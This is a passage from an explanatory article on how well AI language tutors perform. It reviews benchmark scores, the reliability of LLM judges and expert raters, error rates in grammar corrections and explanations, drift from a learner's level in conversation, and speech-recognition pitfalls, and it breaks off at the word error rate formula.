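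Edgell and colleagues asked practitioners whether the tasks and criteria made sense. They kept ratings from 221 people in 45 countries, although over half lived in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. Most were teachers, and 86% reported at least ten years' experience in education. The group rated 474 of the tasks, giving them an average of 4.42 out of 5 for realism and 4.18 for the quality of the criteria.

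### How nine models scored

Nine models answered every task three times, which produced 27,000 answers. Experts in the validation study had about ten minutes to mark each answer, so marking all 27,000 by hand would have taken about 4,500 hours. Edgell and colleagues instead used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. At about $0.003 per answer, the whole job would cost roughly $80.

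| Model | All 1,000 tasks | 267 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% | 66.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8% | 53.3% |
| Magistral Small | 50.7% | 40.1% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the top three models, have all released stronger ones since.

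The hard tasks are those on which each of the top three models scored below 80%. These models' lower scores of 69.9% to 73.4% are partly a result of the selection, since the tasks were chosen because the models did badly on them. But the other six models' scores weren't used in the selection, and they also fell by 11 to 13 points. Either these tasks are harder, or their criteria are stricter or less well written.

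All the models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities, but less well at the main things a tutor does: holding a conversation, giving feedback and evaluating a learner's performance. GPT 5.4 came second overall, but as a conversation partner it scored below Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the questions that learners ask, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first (82.9%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (81.5%) and GPT 5.4 (78.2%). The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a learner choosing a tutor.

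Every model also broke some of the benchmark's general rules, which cover suitability for the learners, CEFR level, cultural sensitivity, available resources and data privacy. For example, a reference to eating pork in material for a Muslim setting would break these rules. Most tasks have few penalties for such breaches and models rarely incur them, so they hardly affect the total scores. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model can still occasionally produce something unsuitable.

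### What the scores leave out

Each L2-Bench task consists of one request and one answer, so the conversation score doesn't measure whether a model remembers an earlier correction or notices that its explanation confused the learner. Edgell and colleagues therefore advise caution about the weak conversation results, and plan to add longer exchanges. One of the shared criteria for conversation, worth 8 points, is that the reply comes without much delay, which the judge can't check because it receives only text.

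A more serious gap is that none of the shared criteria for feedback requires the explanation to be true. They reward an answer for estimating the cause of an error, concentrating on what matters most, including an explanation, model or hint, suggesting practice and mentioning something the learner did well. The criteria for a particular task may cover accuracy, but a score of 85.5% does not mean that 85.5% of a model's explanations are correct.

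L2-Bench covers only British and American English. Models have more training text in English than in any other language, so a high score is weak evidence about a tutor for Finnish or Icelandic. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) mentions a separate benchmark for Chinese, CLTE, which tests knowledge of the language and culture as well as the quality of teaching.

Edgell and colleagues also left out whether learners learn more with a higher-scoring model. Answering that would require following learners over time.

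### What does "expert-approved" mean?

Some of the practitioners themselves marked answers against the L2-Bench criteria, and they gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time. Because answers pass most criteria, agreement would be high even by chance. Two raters who each passed 91% of criteria at random would agree about 84% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that allows for this:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

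D_o is how much the raters disagreed, and D_e is how much they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The practitioners' alpha was 0.362, and Edgell and colleagues list anything below 0.667 as unreliable. That alpha implies the practitioners would have disagreed about 16% of the time by chance, so their actual rate of 10.2% was only about a third lower.

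They defend the result by arguing that good teachers use different methods and apply different standards. The ratings of the tasks themselves offer some support for this, since consistent differences in strictness between raters accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation. But the rest of the variation combines real differences between tasks with random error, so it doesn't show that the raters would have agreed once strictness was taken into account.

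The defence is more convincing for some questions than others. Anyone can look up whether German *mit* takes the dative, but two good teachers may disagree about whether a beginner needs to hear about the dative yet. Low agreement about when to teach a rule is no reason to doubt experts on the rule itself. A report on a tutor should therefore give separate figures for accuracy and teaching quality, because a combined score doesn't show which of them the experts disagreed about.

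An LLM judge doesn't remove the disagreement, since people have to decide whether its verdicts are right. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which also allows for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the raters agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Edgell and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of raters on 92.3% of 326 criteria, with a kappa of 0.746. By chance it would have matched about 70%, so it covered roughly three quarters of the distance from there to perfect agreement. (Their appendix gives 0.719 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.746 for a rival judge, DeepSeek V3.2. Both count as "substantial" agreement on the conventional scale.)

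The judge's higher figure, 0.746 against the experts' 0.362, doesn't mean that it is more reliable than the experts. Edgell and colleagues say that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person.

The judge also belongs to the same family as the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7, and might give higher scores to answers like its own. To check, Edgell and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the DeepSeek judge on answers from one model. The two judges agreed on 92.3% of the criteria, but their rankings of the competencies from strongest to weakest had a correlation of only 0.196. The competency scores were very close together, so small differences could reorder them. The gap between the top three models is also small, at about two points, so their order may be unreliable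 too.

AI judges may also be least reliable on the criteria that matter most for a tutor. Mussabayev and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dialogues in which they knew which replies broke the rules. It was right 84.4% of the time overall and 100% on responding to a student's emotions, but only 72% on whether the tutor had explained something and adapted it to the student. More reasoning may not help. When Edgell and colleagues had judges write a critique before each verdict, the judges' agreement with human raters fell.

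L2-Bench also has a reference answer for every task, which the judge uses as a guide. AI models drafted these answers, experts revised them, and another expert approved each one. When practitioners marked the approved answers, the answers met only 80.9% of the criteria, although they were supposed to meet nearly all of them.

The practitioners also compared reference answers with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without knowing which was which. They preferred the reference answer 51.3% of the time, far below Edgell and colleagues' target of 70%. They showed a clear preference only on tasks about learners' emotions, where 64% chose the reference answer. They had to pick one answer each time, so the near-even split may come partly from practitioners who saw no difference.

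In L2-Bench, an "expert-approved" answer is one that particular experts revised and signed off on, though other experts might still reject parts of it. A score of 100% therefore doesn't represent how a good human teacher would score, so the best model's 85.5% doesn't mean it is 14.5 points below a good teacher.

The same caution applies when a company calls its tutor expert-approved. Readers need to know how many experts marked each answer, whether they worked separately and how they settled their differences. If only one expert marked each answer, nobody can tell how much a second would have disagreed.

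## How often are written corrections and explanations wrong?

In tests with short English sentences, recent large language models correct ordinary grammar mistakes almost every time. Their explanations are less reliable. In two recent studies of English, about one in twenty was wrong. In real essays, models also change acceptable wording and leave some errors uncorrected. How often they do so depends heavily on their instructions and on what the marker counts as a mistake.

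### GPT-4's explanations in German and Chinese

In an early test from 2023, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, to explain every error in 30 German sentences written by learners. They gave it instructions, one worked example and the corrected version of each sentence. GPT-4 covered only 60.2% of the errors, and only 67.5% of the errors it described were real. When the researchers added a hand-made list of the corrections to each prompt, it covered 82.4% of the errors, and 86.2% of those it described were real.

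GPT-4 evidently had trouble working out what had changed between a learner's sentence and the corrected one, so Song and colleagues split the job in two. First, a model lists the insertions, deletions, replacements and moves. GPT-4 then writes one explanation for each item on the list. For example, one learner wrote *Ich möchte machen ein termin* instead of *Ich möchte einen Termin machen* ("I would like to make an appointment"). The list for that sentence says that *machen* moves to the end, *ein* becomes *einen*, and *termin* gets a capital letter. To produce the German lists, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 500 sentence pairs that they had marked up themselves, and it found 92.3% of the changes in a separate test.

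Two German teachers marked 1,986 explanations from the two-step method and judged 93.9% fully correct. The remaining 121 contained these mistakes:

| Mistake in the explanation | Number | Share of all explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description of the change | 65 | 3.3% |
| Wrong reason | 29 | 1.5% |
| Nonexistent error | 15 | 0.8% |
| Wrong label for the type of error | 12 | 0.6% |

More than half of the faulty explanations described the change wrongly but gave the right reason for it. In 31 of them, GPT-4 wrote that a word had been inserted or deleted but left a blank where the word should have been. A learner would find that puzzling but would be unlikely to learn a false rule from it. If we count only explanations that gave a wrong reason or described a nonexistent error, the failure rate falls from 6.1% to 2.2%. But the 6.1% leaves out 67 errors that the teachers found GPT-4 had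 not explained.

One Chinese teacher marked 302 explanations and judged 98.0% correct. The Chinese task was easier, averaging 1.6 changes per sentence compared with 3.2 in German. The teacher also pointed out that 28% of the corrected Chinese sentences still contained errors that GPT-4 had not been asked to look for.

Some explanations were also correct but of little use. One learner wrote *yánzhòngxìng de wèntí* ("seriousness problem") instead of *yánzhòng de wèntí* ("serious problem"). GPT-4's explanation identified *yánzhòng* as the correct word for "serious" here but left out what was wrong with *yánzhòngxìng*, so the learner had no rule to apply to similar pairs of words.

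### Six models and twenty sentences

Song and colleagues supplied the corrected sentences, but an AI tutor has to write its own. Šekrst and Kovačić tested how well six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did this in February 2026. They based their twenty test sentences on mistakes in homework by biotechnology students learning English for their field. Fifteen contained 39 grammar errors in total, in verb agreement, articles, tense, prepositions and word forms. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a scientist would use a technical term.

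Every model received the same instructions to act as a teacher of academic and specialist English and to find, correct and explain all the errors. Two raters with postgraduate training in applied linguistics marked the grammar. An expert in biotechnical English and a language teacher marked the terminology. The raters agreed on more than 90% of their judgements before discussing the rest.

| Model | Grammar errors repaired | Unsuitable terms found |
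|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 of 39 (97%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| GPT-5 | 39 of 39 (100%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 38 of 39 (97%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |

Even the few misses in grammar were defensible. One sentence began "Researcher conducted a experiment", and the reference correction was "A researcher". "The researcher" counted as a miss, although it would be right if the reader already knew who the researcher was. In another sentence, a treatment "effected positively on" recovery. The correction used the verb "affected" and counted as a miss because it differed from the reference.

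These scores show that the models handle common English errors very well, but a model that fails to correct 5% of such errors would still correct all 39 about one time in seven. The scores cover only the corrections, and Šekrst and Kovačić give no figure for how many explanations were true.

An accuracy score can also miss inconsistency. As described earlier, GPT-4o switched between *suggest* and *suggests* without comment, but it lost no marks because both forms are defensible. Claude Opus 4.6 compared both forms in its reply and explained the competing rules.

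The models differed far more on terminology. A specialist teacher would correct four terms in the learner's sentence about the colour of tomatoes: "fat-liking" to "lipophilic" or "fat-soluble", "colored substance" to "pigment", "the family of plant colors" to "carotenoid family", and "heart and blood vessel diseases" to "cardiovascular diseases".

GPT-4o changed none of them, so a student using it would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "fat-soluble" and gave "lipophilic" as the technical word, proposed "carotenoid pigment", and corrected the name of the diseases. It also explained why the everyday phrases don't suit scientific writing. GPT-5 made a similar correction and added that a pigment is coloured by definition.

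Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the learner that two of the five sentences were "grammatically correct and well-constructed". It was right about the grammar, but it had been told to give feedback on specialist English. Opus, from the same company, had the same grammar score but found three times as many terms. A good grammar score is therefore weak evidence of how a tutor will handle vocabulary and register.

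The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. All five sentences were about lycopene, so the ranking might change in law or nursing. GPT-5 is scored out of 15 because one of its answers was empty. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4o found 4 of 18 terms before it was given course details, so differences of two or three terms between models mean little. All three companies have released stronger models since February.

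### Why automatic scores hid the difference

Šekrst and Kovačić also scored the answers with two standard automatic measures. GLEU counts the short word sequences that a corrected sentence shares with a reference correction, and deducts points for keeping learner wording that the reference changed. BERTScore represents each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, and uses these lists to measure how closely the two sentences match. A perfect match scores 1 on both measures.

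On the grammar sentences, every model scored at least 0.937 on GLEU and 0.997 on BERTScore, in line with the raters. On the terminology sentences, the scores bore little relation to what the models had found:

| Model | Terms found | GLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 19 | 0.501 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 19 | 0.476 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 19 | 0.473 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 19 | 0.254 | 0.92 |

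GPT-4o scored within 0.025 of Claude Opus 4.6 on GLEU and slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, even though Gemini 3 Flash found more than five times as many terms as GPT-4o. This is because GLEU scores the whole sentence, and most of the sentence didn't need correcting. Suppose the reference says that the colour "comes from a lipophilic pigment that belongs to the carotenoid family and helps protect against cardiovascular diseases". With its opening words about red tomatoes, that sentence has 22 words, of which 18 are already in the learner's version and the other four contain all the technical vocabulary.

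GLEU also gives no credit for a correct synonym. A model that writes "fat-soluble" where the reference has "lipophilic" loses points, which lowers the better models' scores towards GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored so low mainly because it returned two sentences unchanged, which scored 0.017 and 0.042.

BERTScore fails for a different reason. It gives high scores to sentences that mean the same thing, and "heart and blood vessel diseases" means "cardiovascular diseases". The learner's mistake was stylistic, so a measure of meaning could hardly detect it. A company that reported only these two scores could make GPT-4o look as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at correcting scientific English.

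### False corrections and missed errors in real essays

Learners' essays are messier than prepared sentences, with several overlapping errors and many phrases that are awkward but not wrong. Researchers usually measure a model's corrections of such texts by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's changes that match those of human experts, so low precision suggests false corrections. Recall is the share of the experts' corrections that the model also made, so low recall suggests missed errors.

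Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on 4,477 sentences from essays, mostly by learners of English. They compared a plain request to fix all errors with instructions to change as little as possible. The stricter instructions included eight example corrections and a list of 25 types of error. The researchers then refined these instructions by trial and error, with the help of another model. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show the trade-off:

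| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 53% | about 74% |
| Change as little as possible | 74% | 68% |
| The same, refined by trial and error | 82% | about 66% |

The approximate recall figures follow from the study's combined score, F0.5, which counts precision more heavily than recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

In this formula, P is precision and R is recall. With the refined instructions, Gemini had a precision of 82.29 and an F0.5 of 78.32, so its recall was about 65.7.

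With the plain request, which is closest to what a learner would type, almost half of Gemini's changes were ones the experts had not made. With the stricter instructions, Gemini made many fewer of these changes but also left more errors uncorrected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar results with the strict but unrefined instructions, with precision of 75% and 79% and recall of 68% and 64%.

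The amount of text in a request also mattered. The stricter results come from requests containing 15 sentences each. In a separate trial with the strict instructions, Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, and 51% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a long input spreads the model's attention too thinly for stylistic rewriting, but they didn't test this. A tutor in a chat usually corrects one message at a time, the setting where models made the most changes.

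Another remedy is to run the model several times and keep only the changes that recur. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that this reduces needless changes and makes results vary less when the prompt is reworded. The study did not address missed errors.

### How many of those changes are really wrong?

A precision of 53% means that 47% of the model's changes did not match the experts' corrections, but some of those changes may still be correct. The experts wrote down one way of correcting each sentence, and there are often others. If an expert changes "people is suffering" to "people are suffering" and the model writes "people suffer", the model's change counts as a false correction and can also count as a missed error.

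In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on corrected essays and collected 1,730 of its changes that differed from the experts'. They had two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, judge which version was better. Where the models disagreed, people decided without knowing which version was whose. GPT-4o's version was judged better in 35.6% of cases and the experts' in 26.2%, and the two were judged equally good in 38.2%.

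So about three quarters of the apparent mistakes were acceptable English. If the same proportion held for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 12% of its changes would be worse than the experts' with the plain request, and about 5% with the refined instructions. These estimates are rough because the proportion comes from a different model, trained to edit sparingly. A model that rewrites sentences freely may well make a different mix of good and bad changes.

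The judges also compared two corrected versions with each other, so their judgments don't show whether the original was wrong, which is what a learner wants to know. If a tutor changes "big" to "large", the new sentence may be just as good, but a learner who thinks "big" was an error has learned something false. The true rate of false corrections is probably between the share of changes that are worse than the experts' and the share that differ from the experts' at all.

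Labib and colleagues also broke the results down by type of error. Their version of GPT-4o corrected 96% of spelling mistakes, 85% of errors in subject-verb agreement and 82% of missing articles and similar words. It corrected only 48% of wrongly chosen verbs and 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. More than half of the adjectives and adverbs it added did not match the experts' corrections. The twenty-sentence test showed a similar split between grammar and terminology. Unlike agreement, which follows a rule, the right choice of noun depends on what the writer meant.

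The agreement score of 85% is still well below the 97% to 100% that Šekrst and Kovačić found for grammar. The models and the marking both differed. Šekrst and Kovačić's raters could discuss an unexpected correction, while in the essay tests software compared each change with a fixed answer. The models may also have seen some of these public essays during training, which would make their scores too high.

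### Has the quality of explanations improved?

A learner may get no explanation. When Šekrst and Kovačić pasted their twenty sentences into ChatGPT without instructions, it returned only the corrected versions. To explain a correction, a tutor has to recognise what kind of error the learner made. Ye and colleagues tested this ability on a large scale in 2025.

One study used 1,000 English essays, half by children aged 9 to 11 and half by pupils aged 12 to 18. Experienced teachers corrected them and gave each of the 8,676 errors one of 29 labels, a severity rating and an explanation. The models received the corrections and had to supply the labels, ratings and explanations themselves. With brief instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing the teachers' label for 72% of the younger pupils' errors and 76% of the older pupils'. With definitions and an example, OpenAI's o3 reached 76% and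 78%.

Ye and colleagues also asked English teachers from outside the project to label 1,000 of the errors. Their labels matched the official ones for 80% of the younger pupils' errors and 77% of the older pupils'. The best models tested were close to the teachers for older pupils and somewhat behind for younger ones, whose errors more often combined several problems. Stronger models have come out since the study.

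An explanation can be correct even when the error is mislabelled. In the answer where GPT-4o wrongly called *check* an adjective, it also mislabelled the error in "clothes is" as a badly chosen verb, but correctly explained that the plural subject needs *are*.

Ye and colleagues scored the explanations only by how much their wording overlapped with the experts'. On one such measure, BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, the human teachers scored about 5 because they explained errors in their own words. The measure therefore can't show whether an explanation is true.

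People therefore have to read the explanations. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), four English teachers with at least nine years' experience rated 581 comments on essays. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the comments for a compulsory university course in which 1,899 students produced 20,255 drafts. All the comments started from GPT-4o's own corrections, so the ratings cover both the corrections and the explanations.

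Coyne and colleagues compared a simple prompt with a two-step method based on the one from 2023. They also tried fixed templates, which software filled in according to the type of error. In a sample balanced across systems and levels, the teachers gave these ratings:

| Method | Correction valid | Comment factually correct | Says what is wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 98% | 96% | 99% |
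| Two-step method | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Templates | 92% | 92% | 28% |

The elaborate method no longer had a clear advantage. It was rated slightly lower overall than the simple prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. Each system contributed only about 95 comments to this sample, so the gap between 96% and 92% is about four comments. The teachers rated only the comments the systems produced, so the ratings don't show whether the simple prompt missed more errors, as plain prompting did in 2023.

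The templates were as factually correct as the two-step method but rarely gave a reason. A tutor can make few factual mistakes by explaining very little, so reports of its accuracy should also measure how much it explains.

The newest figures come from Preply, a company that connects learners with human tutors online. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a feature that now runs for all of Preply's English learners. It takes transcripts of what learners said in lessons, which another model has corrected, and explains the errors in writing. The researchers compared GPT-5.4 with two much smaller models they had trained for the task, one of which Preply now uses.

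Another model, GPT-5.5, first judged the explanations, accepting 99% of those by GPT-5.4 and 94% to 95% of those by the small models. One person then checked every explanation and a second settled the disagreements, which put the acceptance rate for all three models at about 95%. The remaining 5% or so explained the wrong part of the sentence, stated a false rule, proposed a bad correction or were not useful. GPT-5.5 had rejected only 1% of GPT-5.4's explanations, so it missed roughly four fifths or more of the faulty ones. Celikik and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 favoured a model from its own family.

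The explanations were more reliable than the error detection. In a sample of ordinary lessons, the small model that Preply uses matched the human markers on 56% of the learners' errors. This count is strict because the model had to name the same grammar point and pick out exactly the same words. Still, the 95% applies only to explanations the model gave, and learners got none for the errors it missed.

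The studies found that roughly 4% to 8% of explanations were wrong in 2023, 2024 and 2026, although the models improved greatly in that time. The tasks differ too much for these similar rates to prove that progress has stalled. For example, the German teachers counted a blank in a description as a fault, while Preply's markers accepted weak explanations as long as they were correct.

### Why other languages may have different rates

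The Chinese result from 2023 does not hold for harder material. *RE²* (2025) reports that only 71% of GPT-4o's explanations of Chinese errors were accurate, compared with 98% for the older GPT-4 in the test by Song and colleagues. In the newer task, GPT-4o had to give the type of error, its cause and a suggested repair. The sentences also came from Chinese school exams, which probably contain subtler errors than the simple slips in the earlier test. GPT-4o's explanations were much better when it was given rough official ones.

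In some languages it is also harder to say what a complete explanation would be. *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Arabic writer who misspells "their friends" in the sentence "their friends came". One of the two mistakes in the word is that the hamza, a sign for a catch in the throat, is on the wrong letter. It belongs on the letter *waw* because the vowel there is *u*. The vowel is *u* because the noun's role in the sentence puts it in the nominative case.

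An explanation that mentions only the spelling rule is true, but the learner may repeat the mistake in the next sentence, where the noun has a different role. Whether to mark that explanation as correct is a matter of judgement. Elhady and Kallas designed a detailed scheme for classifying such explanations into 374 types, and each applied it to 1,000 corrected words. They agreed exactly on 78.7%. With a looser scheme, markers could easily arrive at quite different error rates for the same tutor.

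### How small error rates add up

A learner who practises regularly reads many explanations, so even with a low error rate they will see a wrong one sooner or later. If errors are independent and occur at the 6.1% rate found in the German test, the chance of at least one wrong explanation in 20 is 1 − 0.939²⁰, or about 72%.

| Share of explanations that are wrong | Average number wrong in 20 | Chance of at least one in 20 | Chance of at least one in 100 |
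|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% (any fault, GPT-4 in German) | 1.2 | 72% | over 99% |
| 5% (GPT-5.4 in Preply's test) | 1 | 64% | over 99% |
| 1.5% (wrong reasons only, GPT-4 in German) | 0.3 | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% | 63% |

Because mistakes tend to cluster, the real chances are lower than these, but the average number of wrong explanations per learner stays the same.

The error rate would have to be about 0.5% for a learner to have less than a 10% chance of seeing a wrong explanation among 20 independent ones. Preply's markers found about ten times that rate for GPT-5.4.

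## Where are tutors less reliable than in written exercises?

Most tests so far gave a model one typed sentence or essay at a time, but conversation is harder for a tutor. Over many turns, the tutor's language can drift from the learner's level, and it may leave mistakes uncorrected to keep the conversation going. When the learner speaks, software may also transcribe the words wrongly before the tutor can correct them. Models are also weaker in languages with little text to learn from.

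### Drifting away from the learner's level

An AI tutor prompted to write for a beginner may gradually stop doing so. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan measured this in Spanish with four small open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt set the level at A1, B1 or C1, and the student always opened with *Hola*. Each model held 30 conversations at each level, for a total of 360 conversations of nine turns each.

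The researchers scored the tutor's messages on several measures of difficulty, including the Fernández Huerta formula, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences. Compared with A1 messages, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points lower on average and C1 messages 12 to 17 points lower, so the prompts had an effect. But the messages generally became harder to read as the conversations went on, and the gaps between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift.

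The simulated student may have contributed to the drift. It had no instructions about its own level, so it could have led the tutor to write harder Spanish by doing so itself. A real beginner would keep writing simple sentences. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan doubt that this matters much, because models also drift from their system prompts in conversations with real users. A bigger weakness of the study is that no learner read the messages, and the readability formulas may not work well on short ones.

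In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) recruited six students of Japanese, five of them at roughly A1 or A2, to judge a model's replies. Each student held four six-turn spoken conversations with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than those in the Spanish test. After each reply, the students marked the words they didn't understand and said whether they followed the overall meaning.

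Each conversation used a different way of controlling the level. The basic prompt only named the level. The detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the student knew. In another version, the model wrote five replies, and software estimated their difficulty and chose one. The last version controlled difficulty while the model was writing.

| Method | Replies understood | Words not understood |
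|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% |
| Choosing among five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% |
| Control during writing | 83.3% | 8.0% |

For the last method, a second, much smaller model looks at the 50 likeliest next tokens and scores how well each would lead to a sentence at the right level. The software then combines the two models' scores:

combined score = λ · level score + (1 − λ) · original score

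Jin and colleagues set λ, the weight on the level model's score, at 0.8 for the students. Suppose, using invented scores, that the main model gives a difficult word 5 and an easy word 4, while the level model gives them 1 and 4. Without the level model, the difficult word has a 73% chance of being chosen. With it, the combined scores are 1.8 for the difficult word and 4.0 for the easy one, so the easy word has a 90% chance.

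The share of words the students didn't understand rose gradually over the six turns with the prompts, as in the Spanish simulations, but stayed low with control during writing. The level model scores every new token, so its effect doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer, unlike that of an instruction given at the start, which can.

The real benefit may be smaller than the improvement from 39.4% to 83.3%. Six students gave all the ratings, and they differed widely on the same method. In a separate simulation with 75 conversations per method, the share of words above the target level fell only from 15.7% with the basic prompt to 13.3% with control during writing. GPT-4 Turbo with the detailed prompt reached 13.7%. Control during writing also requires access to the model's scores for each possible token, so a teacher setting up an ordinary chatbot can't use it.

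In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that uses only prompts. Their software measures the level of each earlier message and inserts an instruction before it to write at that level. If the tutor's third reply was at B2, the history now shows a request for B2 before it. Every earlier message therefore appears to have followed its instruction, and the final instruction specifies the level the learner needs.

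They tested an early Gemini model on English conversations of up to 20 turns that deliberately mixed all six levels. A separate program judged the level of each reply, counting the step from A1 to A2 as 1. The table gives the mean squared error and its square root, which is roughly the typical distance from the requested level.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in levels |
|---|---|---|
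| Instructions only | 1.62 | 1.3 |
| Rewritten history, no sample conversations | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary sample conversations (best result) | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten history with sample conversations (best result) | 0.54 | 0.7 |

In the instructions-only version, the request for a level came immediately before the reply, so a learner who keeps reminding a chatbot to "stay at A2" may still get replies a whole level off. Some of the remaining error comes from the program that judged the levels, whose own mean squared error against an expert was as high as 0.4.

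Google, OpenAI and Alibaba have all released stronger models since these tests. These models may keep to a given level more closely, but showing this would require testing them over a whole conversation, because a model whose first reply is at the right level may not stay there through the tenth.

### Letting mistakes pass

Designers often tell AI tutors not to correct every mistake, because constant correction would turn a conversation into a grammar exercise. Jin and colleagues instructed their tutors to ignore grammar mistakes because they wanted students to become comfortable speaking.

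*Using Adaptive Empathetic Responses for Teaching English* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a spoken tutor that left at least two turns between grammar corrections. Twelve Mandarin speakers used it, averaging 14.5 turns and 1.9 corrections each. Some agreed that a tutor should correct only serious errors in conversation, but others asked for feedback and were dismayed when the tutor didn't notice their mistakes.

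The text-based chatbot in *Personalized Language Learning with an LLM Chatbot* by M. Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues (2026) corrected only the first mistake it found in each message, to avoid overloading the learner. It also ignored errors that its software labelled as punctuation, noun, orthography or "other".

Tutors can also avoid interrupting the conversation by saving corrections for the end. M. Kamelabad and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive corrections either immediately or in a summary after the chat. Among the 54 who finished, nearly all of them Czech, the two groups' gains in grammar did not differ significantly, though students had a better experience with immediate correction. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

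When a tutor doesn't correct an error, that may therefore be by design, as with Duolingo's Video Call. Even if the model detects every error, a learner who assumes that an uncorrected sentence is right will sometimes be wrong.

### From sound to transcript to reply

Many voice tutors combine three programs. A speech recogniser turns the learner's voice into a transcript, an LLM writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The LLM never receives the sound. The tutors built by Jin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both worked this way and used OpenAI's Whisper as the recogniser.

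A recogniser uses the sounds in the recording, but also what it has learned about which words tend to go together, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains. In simplified form, it looks for the words with the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

A speech recogniser chooses words by how well they fit the recording and how likely people are to say them. Older recognisers had separate components for sounds and word sequences. Current ones use a single model for both, but how likely the words are still influences the result.

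Those expectations can lead the recogniser to correct a learner's mistake without flagging it. Suppose our beginner says *Hoy soy cansado* aloud. To use invented numbers, the recording might fit *soy* four times as well as *estoy*, while *estoy cansado* might be ten times as common as *soy cansado* in the training data. The recogniser would then favour *estoy* by 10 to 4 and write *Hoy estoy cansado*. The LLM would receive a correct sentence and praise it. A stronger LLM wouldn't help, because the mistake is no longer in the text.

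Speech recognition can also introduce mistakes that the learner didn't make. If a learner pronounces *estoy* unclearly and the recogniser transcribes it as *soy*, the tutor will explain a rule that the learner had followed. In one conversation with the tutor built by Li and colleagues, recognition errors led to nonsensical grammar feedback that confused the user.

One of the 14 people who tried that tutor also reported that it treated stammers and other disfluencies as grammar errors. Its corrections came from a version of Llama 2 trained on typed conversations, where people rarely stammer. In a test on 100 transcribed sentences, GPT-4 Turbo rated only 58% of that model's corrected versions as grammatical. These models are all old now, but any tutor that treats speech like writing could make the same mistake.

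If a transcript leaves out every "um" and "uh", the tutor has no way to tell a fluent speaker from one who pauses before every verb. Many recognisers leave them out because they learned from edited text, according to *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025). *Beyond WER* (2026) recommends giving learners two transcripts, one that keeps every hesitation so they can judge their fluency, and a tidied one for feedback on meaning.

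Even with a perfect transcript, the LLM may change too much of the learner's wording, as it does with essays. *End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that a chain of separate programs is prone to both the recogniser's errors and the LLM's over-correction.

### How well do recognisers transcribe learners?

Researchers usually report a word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

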